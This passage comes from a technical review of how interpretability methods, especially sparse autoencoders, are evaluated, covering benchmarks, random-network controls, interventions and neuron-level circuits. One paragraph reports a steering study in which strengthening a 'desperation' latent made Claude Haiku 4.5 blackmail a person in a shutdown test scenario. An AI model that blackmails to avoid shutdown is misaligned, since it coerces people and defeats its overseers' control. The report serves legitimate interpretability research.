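Several atoms together can match t even more closely. Suppose ten atoms with unrelated starting directions all turn towards t by the full amount and are active together with equal strength. Their contributions along t add up to 6. Their random parts are nearly at right angles to one another, so they add up to a vector of length only about 0.8 × √10, or 2.5. The sum of the ten atoms therefore has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with t. The SAEs in this experiment had about 160 active latents per input, which is enough for some groups of this kind.

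Korznikov and colleagues calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that any soft-frozen atom can point exactly at a given concept. But an atom can be useful without exact alignment, so a better test is to tighten the rule, which they also did. The last row of the table below is a frozen decoder with the same kind of random start, and the second column gives the largest similarity an atom can reach with a direction at right angles to its start.

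| Minimum similarity to start | Possible similarity to t | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Scores for probing and editing barely change as the rule tightens from 0.80 to 0.95, which Korznikov and colleagues take as evidence that these scores are insensitive to what the atoms have learned. But the largest change comes between the last two rows, where letting the atoms turn by just 18 degrees raises explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69 and editing from 0.56 to 0.68. This small movement is learned, so learning still contributes substantially to both scores.

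Training the decoder atoms does not improve probing, which depends only on when latents are active, and the encoder determines that. The same is true of the interpretability score. A frozen decoder is therefore a weak control for both measures, since the encoder can still learn. The frozen encoder is the right comparison. It scores 0.638 for probing with one latent, a little over 60 per cent of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, which is still a lot for random weights. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of random latents, a few will happen to be related to almost any concept.

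Korznikov and colleagues reasonably argue that defending SAEs by saying that groups of atoms, not single atoms, represent concepts would give up the main reason for using SAEs, since researchers label, steer and edit individual latents. Their experiment shows that good scores on these tests do not require individual atoms to point at concepts, but not that random atoms are as good as learned ones. They describe the paper as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

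### Whether the benchmarks track the truth

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) evaluates the measures of overall quality in SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs on language models. It checks whether each measure gives consistent results when repeated, improves as an SAE trains, distinguishes between different SAEs, and agrees with the truth when the truth is known.

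For the last check, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the artificial data from SynthSAEBench and built artificial versions of the tests. Chanin also included an oracle, an ideal SAE whose atoms are the 4,096 most common true directions and whose codes are exactly right. The oracle should score highest on any sensible measure.

One measure, spurious correlation removal (SCR), failed this check badly. SCR trains a classifier on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men, and tests whether switching off a few latents removes the bias. At its standard setting, which switches off ten latents, it ranked the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When it switched off 500, SAEs whose atoms matched the true directions better tended to get worse scores (rank correlation −0.64).

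A related measure, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), tests whether switching off the latents for one category, such as a profession, leaves the classifiers for similar categories unharmed. At its standard setting, TPP had almost no correlation with the ground truth (−0.03). On a real language model, both SCR and TPP scores fell during training when 500 latents were switched off, as if training made the SAEs worse.

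Sparse probing did much better, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 when the SAE had room for at least some of the concepts involved. But it stops improving too early. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE detected single concepts with over 99 per cent accuracy, while the average similarity between their atoms and the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The interpretability and editing tests need real language, so Chanin could not compare them with a known truth.

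However, all of the measures can be checked against broken SAEs on a real model. Chanin took a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B and made two damaged copies. One keeps the encoder but shuffles the atoms, so each latent adds an unrelated direction to the reconstruction. The other has random weights throughout, with a threshold that keeps the usual number of latents active. In the table, sae-probes is a version of sparse probing that uses 113 data sets instead of five, and RAVEL is the editing test that Korznikov and colleagues used.

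| Measure | Original SAE | Shuffled atoms | Random weights | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 | Report; the most reliable |
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 | Report |
| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 | Report |
| RAVEL (overall) | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 | Report |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 | Avoid |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 | Avoid |

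The first three measures do not depend on the atoms at all, as expected from how they work. An SAE could score excellently on probing and interpretability even if its dictionary is unrelated to what its latents detect. Random weights also score surprisingly well, and someone who saw 0.745 on its own might think it came from a weak but meaningful SAE.

The RAVEL score drops to 0.29 for both damaged copies, whereas the frozen controls of Korznikov and colleagues scored between 0.55 and 0.73 on the same model and layer. Their controls probably scored higher because they were only half random. When half of an SAE is frozen, the other half learns to compensate for it, but only the threshold could adapt in Chanin's damaged copies. Freezing half of an SAE therefore tests how much one part needs to learn, while a fully random SAE gives the score a method can get without learning anything.

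Chanin recommends against SCR and TPP, although both detect the damage well. A measure that can distinguish a working SAE from a broken one may still be unable to distinguish a good SAE from a better one, which is what researchers mostly need. Even the recommended measures have trouble with this. Among the measures that carried a usable signal, rankings of four very different SAEs were moderately correlated, at 0.44 on average, but rankings of four variants of the same design were almost uncorrelated, at 0.08.

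Part of the problem is that sparse probing is noisy. With one latent, two single runs need to differ by about 0.035 before the difference means much. The gap between frozen and trained SAEs in the headline comparison is smaller than that (0.69 against 0.72). Chanin recommends reporting reconstruction error, which is far less noisy, but Matching Pursuit shows why reconstruction error is not enough on its own.

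### SAEs trained on random networks

The controls described so far randomise the SAE, whereas Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the network in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used the Pythia family of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each size, they trained TopK SAEs on the finished model, on the model before any training, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. One kind of copy kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each word or piece of a word at the input.

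In the largest model, the interpretability scores for trained and random networks overlapped, even though a random network has learned nothing about language and so should not contain concepts such as "legal". Reconstruction scores were also fairly similar. When a further control gave every word a new random vector each time it appeared, interpretability fell almost to chance.

This last result suggests what the SAEs were finding. In an ordinary random network, the same word always enters as the same vector, and the network's layers scramble that vector without erasing it. Suppose the input is a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz. Multiplying it by any matrix W gives

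Wx = (WD)z

which is a combination of new directions with the same sparse code. A random matrix therefore preserves whatever sparse structure the input had. The rest of the network is not a simple multiplication, but in toy experiments Heap and colleagues found that small random networks with non-linear layers kept this structure too, and may even have made the data sparser.

The latents from random networks mostly responded to single words, such as "trainers" or "papers". Such latents are easy to describe, so they get high scores. Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each latent's activity across words. A latent that responds to only one word has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if the concepts became more abstract. In the random networks, it tended to be lower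 and did not rise in the same way. Only the trained networks had latents that responded to many different words and still had accurate descriptions.

So the similar scores do not mean that SAEs find the same things in trained and random networks. The latents from random networks are not necessarily mistakes either, because a random network still carries information about which word it received. A latent for "papers" may correctly describe a very simple computation. As with the "blue" latent in image networks, an understandable concept can come from the input without the network having learned it.

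The paper's title has changed to reflect this. An earlier version was called "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", which sounds like a claim about SAEs. The current title is about the metrics, and Heap and colleagues now say they do not claim that SAEs capture nothing extra from trained networks.

Other results fit this narrower reading. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic found that interpretability scores did distinguish trained one-layer networks from random ones, and Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap between trained and random networks in their smaller models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAE latents lost most of their stability across training runs when GPT-2 had random weights, so measuring stability can reveal a difference that interpretability scores don't show.

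*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making such comparisons routine by treating them as statistical tests. The title refers to a well-known demonstration in brain imaging, in which careless statistics found signs of activity in a dead fish. A researcher applies the same method to the real network and to B randomised ones, and calculates

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

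If two of 99 randomised networks score at least as high as the real one, p is (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03. The smallest possible p with B randomised networks is 1/(B + 1), so reaching the conventional threshold of 0.05 takes at least 19 of them. This requires a lot of compute if each network needs its own SAE.

What the test can show depends on which weights are randomised. Randomising only one block of layers preserves what the other layers learned, and comparing against a partly trained copy can show whether a concept appeared late in training. The result depends just as much on the score. In the largest Pythia model, average interpretability would probably show no difference between the trained and randomised versions, while entropy in late layers might show a clear one. A very small p-value would show only that the score depends on learning, so a latent for "starts with S" could easily pass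 even if it wrongly fails to activate on "short".

### Networks with known variables

As a compromise between artificial data and ordinary language models, researchers can test extraction methods on a real network whose internal variables are known from how someone built it or from the task it performs.

Compiled transformers belong to the first group. A compiler translates a short program, such as one that counts how often each letter occurs in a word, into the weights of a transformer. The program's variables then have known positions in the activations, so a researcher can check whether an extraction method finds them. These activations come from an actual computation, so researchers don't have to assume how often variables occur together, as they do with artificial activations. InterpBench, a collection of semi-synthetic transformers that *SynthSAEBench* cites, is designed for testing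 methods that look for circuits (the parts of a network that carry out a particular task), not for testing SAEs.

However, a small compiled program may be nothing like a trained language model. It has few variables, and the compiler usually gives each one its own dimensions, so there may be no superposition to undo. The source code also doesn't fully determine which variables are the true ones, because two programs, one based on each description of the rectangle network, might compile to identical weights. The source code shows what the programmer had in mind, which is a reasonable standard for a test but not quite the same as a fact about the network.

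Board games belong to the second group. A language model trained only on lists of chess moves is never given the board, but the moves determine where every piece is. Researchers can therefore label each activation with facts such as "there is a knight on f3" and look for latents that match. Chanin cites work that did this for chess and Othello.

According to Heap and colleagues, the chess study found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones, unlike in their own language experiments. They suggest that this is because rare words in ordinary text correspond to meaningful concepts, while a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. It probably also matters that a latent can earn a high interpretability score by responding to a single word, whereas responding to a single move is usually not enough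 to identify where the pieces are, since that depends on the whole game so far. Tests for information the network must compute are therefore harder to pass by copying the input.

The researcher still chooses which variables describe the board. A network that plays Othello might represent each square as "mine" or "my opponent's" instead of black or white, and an SAE that found this correctly would do badly on a test that used colours. A supervised probe can help show whether the SAE missed something. If no linear probe can decode colours from the activations, their absence from the dictionary is not a failure of the SAE. If a linear probe can decode them easily and the SAE has no matching latents, the SAE has missed information in the activations, although the network may not use it.

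A third approach takes the variables from earlier analysis of an ordinary language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small tends to continue with "Mary", and researchers have traced in some detail how it picks the name that appears only once. Chanin cites a study that used labels for this task to build a supervised dictionary as a standard for judging SAEs. This approach keeps the ordinary model, with whatever superposition it has, but the standard can be no more accurate than the earlier analysis.

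## Whether the network uses the extracted concepts

A latent can match a property perfectly even if the network ignores that property. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a tiny example. Their network takes a number x, computes three hidden neurons with values (x, 0, x), and outputs

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The output therefore always equals the input. A probe can read x from the first neuron without error, but changing that neuron has no effect because its output weight is zero. Activations alone give no basis for preferring the third neuron to the first, since the two always have the same value. PCA would return a direction halfway between them.

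To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers intervene: they change the concept inside the network and watch the output.

### Ablation, steering and patching

If the activation is h = (3, 5) and the concept direction is v = (0.6, 0.8), the reading along v is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8.

- Ablation removes the concept by subtracting the reading times the direction: (3, 5) − 5.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.48, 0.36).
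- Steering adds some of the direction. Adding 2 × v gives (4.2, 6.6).
- Patching replaces the reading with the one from another input. If that reading is 0.6, the result is (3, 5) + (0.6 − 5.8) × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.12, 0.84).

Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, derive the ablation formula as the smallest change that brings the reading to zero. They measure the effect on the output with several measures, including changes in the model's loss and in its score for one answer, and the KL divergence, which measures how far the whole distribution over answers has moved. The KL divergence can therefore capture an intervention that leaves the top answer unchanged but moves a lot of probability among the others.

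With an SAE, "ablating a concept" can mean setting its latent to zero or removing its atom's direction from the activation. Suppose the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the SAE encodes the activation (3, 5) as (3, 5, 0). Setting the third latent to zero changes nothing, because it is already zero, but removing the third atom's direction removes nearly all of the activation.

Each intervention also has its own limitation. Ablation can miss a concept that the network uses, because backup components sometimes take over when a researcher removes the usual one. Steering can push an activation far outside the range that real inputs produce. Patching uses only values that occur for real inputs, but the patched activation as a whole may still be unusual.

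### Changing one attribute and leaving the rest alone

An interchange intervention is a patch combined with a prediction about what the output should become. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark from such predictions. To test whether a feature of the language model Llama2-7B encodes a city's continent, they

1. run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the feature's value;
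2. run it on "Paris is in the continent of" with Tokyo's value in place of the original, which should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia";
3. make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French".

The Cause score is the share of successes in step 2. The Iso score is the share of successes in step 3, averaged over all the other attributes. The final score is the average of the two, so a method gains little by changing every attribute of Paris to Tokyo's. The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, and tests each method on entities or prompts that were not in its training data.

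| Method | Learns from | Score, new entities | Score, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | Nothing | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | Activations | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | Activations | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | Attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DAS | Correct answers after interventions | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | The same, for all attributes at once | 60.1 | 65.6 |

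Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a subspace that, when replaced, changes the output as intended. The multi-task version also penalises changes to other attributes. For PCA and the SAE, Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to choose the relevant components or latents.

An intervention that did nothing would score about 50 on this benchmark, and the SAE scored slightly below that. This SAE was an early design, and newer ones have done better on Gemma-2-2B, but so have partly random SAEs. Multi-task DAS scored highest, but its training rewards almost exactly what the benchmark measures.

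Some pairs of attributes were hard to separate with every method. None of the five supervised methods could change a city's country without affecting its language, or its latitude without affecting its longitude. Huang and colleagues suggest that such failures may reveal how the model organises its knowledge. If so, a perfect score is impossible for some attributes, and a faithful extraction would not list the paired attributes as separate concepts.

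### Which latents steer behaviour

Researchers usually label a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most. A preliminary result published by Anthropic in May 2026 suggests that these texts are a poor guide to what the latent does. Anthropic's researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active latents that both seemed to represent green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

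The two latents had different effects because the effective one fed into later latents for naming colours, including one for saying the word "green", while the other fed into latents for the numerical colour codes that web pages use. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing this other latent changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. A network can therefore use a concept on some prompts and not others, so a failed intervention on one prompt does not show that the network never uses the latent.

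The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent steered the model on a given prompt. They asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates, where a score of 0 means always ranking the right latent first and guessing gives 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each latent. Adding the words that each latent directly promotes barely helped (0.446), while adding its downstream connections instead gave 0.381. With all three, the score was 0.355. The improvement is modest and the sample is small, but it is more striking that Claude did hardly better than guessing from the activating texts alone.

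Another case used a blackmail test, in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the test and refuses to take part. Strengthening one latent related to desperation made the model blackmail the person, but strengthening other latents with similar descriptions did not. The latent that led to blackmail was connected to latents about acting on desperation, while the others were connected to latents about discussing it.

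### Explanations that cannot reproduce the output

Interventions test one concept at a time, but researchers studying image classifiers often want to test a whole explanation, which lists a few concepts for each class and the importance of each. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) argue that the usual tests make these explanations look much better than they are.

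Deletion tests remove concepts in order of importance and measure how fast the classifier's accuracy falls. But nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. Painting part of an image grey, or setting a coefficient to zero, may leave some of the concept behind or damage others. The altered input may also be unlike anything the network normally handles, so accuracy could collapse just because the input was strange.

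Other tests use a surrogate, a function that approximates the network's output from the concepts. The surrogate can perform too much of the calculation itself. For example, the test introduced with the extraction method ConceptSHAP trains an extra neural network with about a million parameters to turn concept scores back into activations. A reader of the explanation would have to perform the same calculation to get from the concepts to the prediction.

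Kumar and Ahuja's alternative, SURF, uses only a weighted sum:

score for class i = αᵢ₁zᵢ₁ + αᵢ₂zᵢ₂ + …

Here zᵢₖ is the amount of class i's k-th concept in the picture, and αᵢₖ is the importance the explanation assigns to it. SURF then adds up the absolute differences between the network's and the surrogate's probabilities for all classes and halves the total. Suppose the network gives dog 0.6, wolf 0.3 and cat 0.1, and the surrogate gives 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Both predict dog, but the error is (0.3 + 0.25 + 0.05)/2 = 0.3.

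To check the tests, Kumar and Ahuja started with a perfect explanation made from the weights of the classifier's final layer. They then randomised the importances, and finally the concepts as well. The table shows the error in the probabilities.

| Explanation | ConceptSHAP's test | ICE's test | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.865 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 0.865 | 0.000 | 0.862 |
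| Random importances and concepts | 0.125 | 0.882 | 0.883 |

ConceptSHAP's test gave the random explanation a better score than the perfect one. The test from ICE, a method based on NMF, did not detect the random importances because it does not use importances.

They then applied SURF to seven extraction methods, with five concepts per class, on an image classifier with about a hundred classes.

| Method | Error in probabilities | Same top class as the network |
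|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD (subspaces) | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD (subspaces) | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE (NMF) | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT (NMF) | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO (singular value decomposition) | 0.932 | 0.2% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful, partly because most of them find each class's concepts using only pictures of that class. Such concepts give little information about how high the class should score on other pictures.

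SURF is a clear improvement on the tests it replaces, but it may underrate some methods. For example, CRAFT's importance scores come from a sensitivity analysis and aren't meant to be coefficients in a sum. A good SURF score also doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. The perfect explanation in the first table restates the final layer's weights, so the reader learns nothing new about how the network recognises a dog. SURF works only on the final layer, where the true relationship between activations and outputs is linear.

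### Accurate predictions from meaningless concepts

A post-hoc concept bottleneck converts a trained network's activations into scores for named concepts, such as "striped", and trains a new classifier on those scores alone. If the classifier is accurate, it seems that it must be reasoning with the concepts.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that a bottleneck can be accurate even when its concepts are meaningless. When they replaced the concepts with random directions, accuracy approached that of the original network as the number of directions grew. Bottlenecks of the same size with real concepts did only marginally better. If the activations lie in a space of m dimensions, projecting an activation onto m random directions almost always gives enough information to reconstruct it. The classifier can then use all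 the information in the activation, regardless of what the concept names mean.

To detect this, they used artificial pictures of objects with a known shape, colour and texture. They knew the correct rule for assigning objects to the 36 classes from these properties, so they could substitute it for the trained classifier. If the "striped" score measures stripes, the correct rule should work too.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Accuracy, trained classifier | Accuracy, correct rule |
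|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, pictures from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct labels, very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task pictures, 25% of labels randomly wrong | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task pictures, labels from an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Guessing would score about 3 per cent. Random mistakes in the labels did little harm because they cancelled out in training, but consistent mistakes, such as labelling a boat as present whenever there is water, become part of the concept.

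"Faithful" here means that a score matches its human label, not that the network relies on the score. But the warning also applies to extracted concepts. A classifier that does well on hundreds of SAE latents may be using them as convenient coordinates, regardless of what each latent represents.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE divides an activation x into a reconstruction x̂ and a remainder x − x̂ that no latent accounts for. Researchers test how much the remainder matters by replacing x with x̂ and running the rest of the network as usual.

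Explained variance does not show whether a network uses the extracted concepts. In Makelov and colleagues' network, the reconstructions (0, 0, x) and (x, 0, 0) each capture half of the variation in the activations (x, 0, x), but the network works perfectly with the first and always outputs zero with the second.

The same thing happens in trained classifiers. *FACE* tested reconstructions from two NMF methods on pictures that the original network had classified correctly. For one class, trains, the network gave the right answer for only 40 per cent of CRAFT's reconstructions. FACE addresses this by minimising

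½ × (reconstruction error) + λ × (KL divergence between the predictions from x and from x̂)

With this second term, the network kept its correct answer on every class tested. For the image network MobileNetV2, ICE had a lower reconstruction error than FACE (0.117 against 0.180) but more than twice the divergence in predictions (0.469 against 0.221). The second term can also change which concepts rank highest. For pictures of rabbits, CRAFT ranked the head first, while FACE ranked the fur first.

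The paper proves that a small divergence limits how far the predictions can move, but the limit is loose at the divergences FACE achieved. An average divergence of 0.22 still allows about a third of the probability to end up on the wrong classes. Much of the remaining evidence for FACE comes from inserting and deleting concepts, so Kumar and Ahuja's objections to deletion tests apply to it.

For language models, a common score is the share of performance recovered. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 normally, 3.2 with the reconstruction, and 10 with the layer's activations set to zero. The reconstruction has recovered 6.8 of a possible 7.0, or 97 per cent. The score is this high only because setting the activations to zero damages the model so badly. The 0.2 rise in loss still means the model typically gives the correct next word about 18 per cent less probability.

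A loss of performance suggests that the dictionary is missing something the network uses, but any disturbance of that size might do some damage. Adding a random vector of the same length as the remainder would be a sensible control. If performance did not fall at all, the dictionary would be complete for typical inputs in the test data, though it could still miss something that matters only rarely, or divide the activations in the wrong way.

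Researchers testing a single latent can avoid the problem by adding the remainder back after changing the latent. This makes the experiment cleaner, but some of the network's computation then passes through the remainder, which nobody has explained.

### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Even a successful intervention can mislead. In the same three-neuron network, an input of 3 gives the hidden activation (3, 0, 3). If we replace its component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the component from an input of 7, the activation becomes (5, 2, 3) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, the same as for an input of 7. This direction doesn't normally carry the input to the output, because the first neuron has no effect on the output and the second is always zero without the patch, but the patch makes it appear to.

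The patch works by combining two neurons. The first varies with the input, so the readings differ, and the patch spreads that difference to the second, which can affect the output. Makelov and colleagues call this activating a dormant pathway.

They found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the earlier task in which the model has to work out that John gave the drink to Mary. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which name comes first, in a layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A value above 100 per cent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

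| What they patched | Preference removed |
|---|---|
| The whole suspect layer | −8% |
| The direction found in that layer | 46.7% |
| Only the part of it that later weights read | 13.5% |
| A direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later weights read | 127.5% |

Patching one direction in a layer had a large effect, but patching the whole layer, which includes that direction, did not. Removing the part of the direction that later weights ignore also eliminated most of the effect. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, so patching can find the right variable.

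*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that some intuitive and desirable explanations would also count as illusions under this definition. It attributes the illusions seen in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. The first objection has some force. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating the coordinates of the three-neuron layer gives the "illusory" direction the role of the genuine one. But they argue that a similar change of coordinates in GPT-2 would be much less natural, because it would have to mix the activations of separate components.

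DAS is especially prone to this problem because it searches for directions that change the output. Ordinary SAE training does not use the output, but a researcher who tries thousands of latents and keeps the ones that steer the network is also searching for such directions, so the check on later weights is worth running in that case too.

### When almost any algorithm fits

Interchange interventions also fail to single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfectly matching explanations of a tiny XOR network. All passed every such test, although they involved different algorithms or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The problem may persist in larger networks. In a network they trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 subnetworks that worked. The researchers suggest requiring an explanation to account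 for all of a network's states, with a causal justification for anything left out.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more general result. To match an algorithm to a network, a researcher uses a reversible map that converts each layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. If the map can be anything at all, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

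- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- no layer loses any information about the input;
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order;
- the network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, the theorem holds because the map itself can run the algorithm. It can identify the input from the activation, calculate the algorithm's variables and store them in separate coordinates. After an intervention, the reverse map only has to return an activation that produces the output the algorithm predicts.

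Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues matched a simple algorithm for the Mary-and-John task to language models that had random weights and could not do the task. The models' answers still agreed with the algorithm after 100 per cent of interchange interventions.

The obvious reply is to restrict the map, but each restriction assumes something about how networks store information.

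| Permitted map | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Select neurons | Each variable has neurons of its own |
| Rotate the activations, then select coordinates | Each variable has a flat subspace at right angles to the others |
| Apply a reversible neural network | Variables may be stored in complicated, curved ways |

The second restriction, which DAS uses, is a reasonable default because linear maps came close to a perfect match in the Mary-and-John experiments only for a fully trained model. But it rules out the overlapping directions of superposition, and it may miss a variable that lies on a curve. More complicated maps can capture those cases, but they also allow the false matches again. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

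Another reply is to test the map on new inputs, where a map that had only memorised its training examples would fail. However, the perfect scores for random networks came from held-out sentences, so new examples of the same kind are not enough. RAVEL's unseen entities and prompts are a harder test. Testing on new inputs assumes that the researcher knows which ones the concept should cover, and that the network handles them the same way as the original ones. If the network handles them differently, an explanation could fail on the new inputs and still be right about the original ones.

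Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network also helps. For the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, an eight-layer map matched the algorithm almost perfectly before and throughout training, while one- and two-layer maps reached a perfect match only later in training. A match using the eight-layer map therefore gives almost no evidence about what the network has learned, but the eventual success of much simpler maps is some evidence that training made the variable easier to find.

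## Whether the network's own neurons already are its concepts

Dictionaries and learned maps require the researcher to assume something about how a network stores its concepts. An alternative is to treat the network's own neurons as its concepts, which needs no training and leaves no reconstruction error. In 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on this approach too soon.

### Why neurons have a special status

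In a transformer, the neurons in dispute are the hidden units of the MLP blocks, which alternate with the attention blocks that move information between words. An MLP block multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number separately, and multiplies by a second matrix. If the neurons' activations are a₁, a₂ and so on, the block's output is

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

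where wᵢ is a fixed output vector for neuron i. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that an SAE does essentially the same thing. The output vectors correspond to the atoms, and the activations to the code.

The non-linear function singles out the neurons' axes. Suppose two neurons receive the values (3, −1) and apply ReLU, which gives (3, 0). If we first rotate the values by 45 degrees, they become (2.83, 1.41), and ReLU leaves them unchanged because both are positive. Rotating back gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 0). The choice of axes therefore affects what the network computes, and researchers call the neurons' axes a privileged basis.

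The residual stream has no privileged basis. It is a running total that each block reads from by multiplying it by weights, and writes to by adding a vector. If someone rotated everything the blocks write and reversed the rotation wherever they read, the network would give the same outputs, apart from minor complications with some kinds of normalisation. So there is no more reason to treat coordinate 12 of the residual stream as a concept than any other direction.

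Neurons therefore have much of what researchers hoped to get from extraction. They exist before anyone looks for them, the weights determine them without any data set, and together they account for everything the MLP blocks do. But the same would be true of a network whose neurons nobody could interpret. A full list of neuron activations also resembles the record of the network's arithmetic that Ayonrinde and Jaburi rejected as neither concise nor illuminating. So the case for neurons depends on whether people can describe them briefly and accurately, and on how many of them are needed for a prediction.

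### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses for subject-verb agreement, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the model's preference for the right verb, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average values. The kept neurons form a good circuit if they preserve the preference on their own and removing only them destroys it.

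Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they compared them with the coordinates of the MLP block's output, whose axes are not privileged. Circuits made of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. A better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with SAEs. Of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons, about 100 were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 did almost perfectly on both tests.

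Arora and colleagues also asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons, chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron in the "say a capital" group could usually make the model answer with the state instead.

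These experiments show that neurons are good units for tracing a particular behaviour. They are weaker evidence that neurons in general are concepts, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons partly for their descriptions. The agreement task also compares only two forms of a verb, so it does not show how many neurons the model needs for a whole prediction.

### One main job

The strongest claim that neurons already are a network's concepts comes from Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026. It argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, much of which came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier. In one well-known circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, had thought that the network was storing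 the car feature in those neurons for later neurons to recover, but now says that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons.

On this account, InceptionV1's later layers were hard to interpret because of faults in its architecture and weak tools for studying it. Cammarata retrained the network with modern improvements but kept the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 per cent in the new version. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the problem, smaller networks should pack more unrelated concepts into each neuron. Instead, their neurons represented broader concepts, with one neuron covering many kinds of car.

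This is good evidence that a network can avoid tangled neurons, but it does not prove what went wrong in InceptionV1, because the improved network is not the original. Cammarata therefore retrained the original architecture and tracked how the neurons that were hardest to interpret developed. These neurons expanded to cover neighbouring concepts, a pattern the essay calls recursive generalisation. In another example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

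Neurons may be the wrong units even if superposition does not cause their polysemanticity, since concepts that do not line up with the neurons also make them polysemantic. The blog post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* adds that non-linear representations can too.

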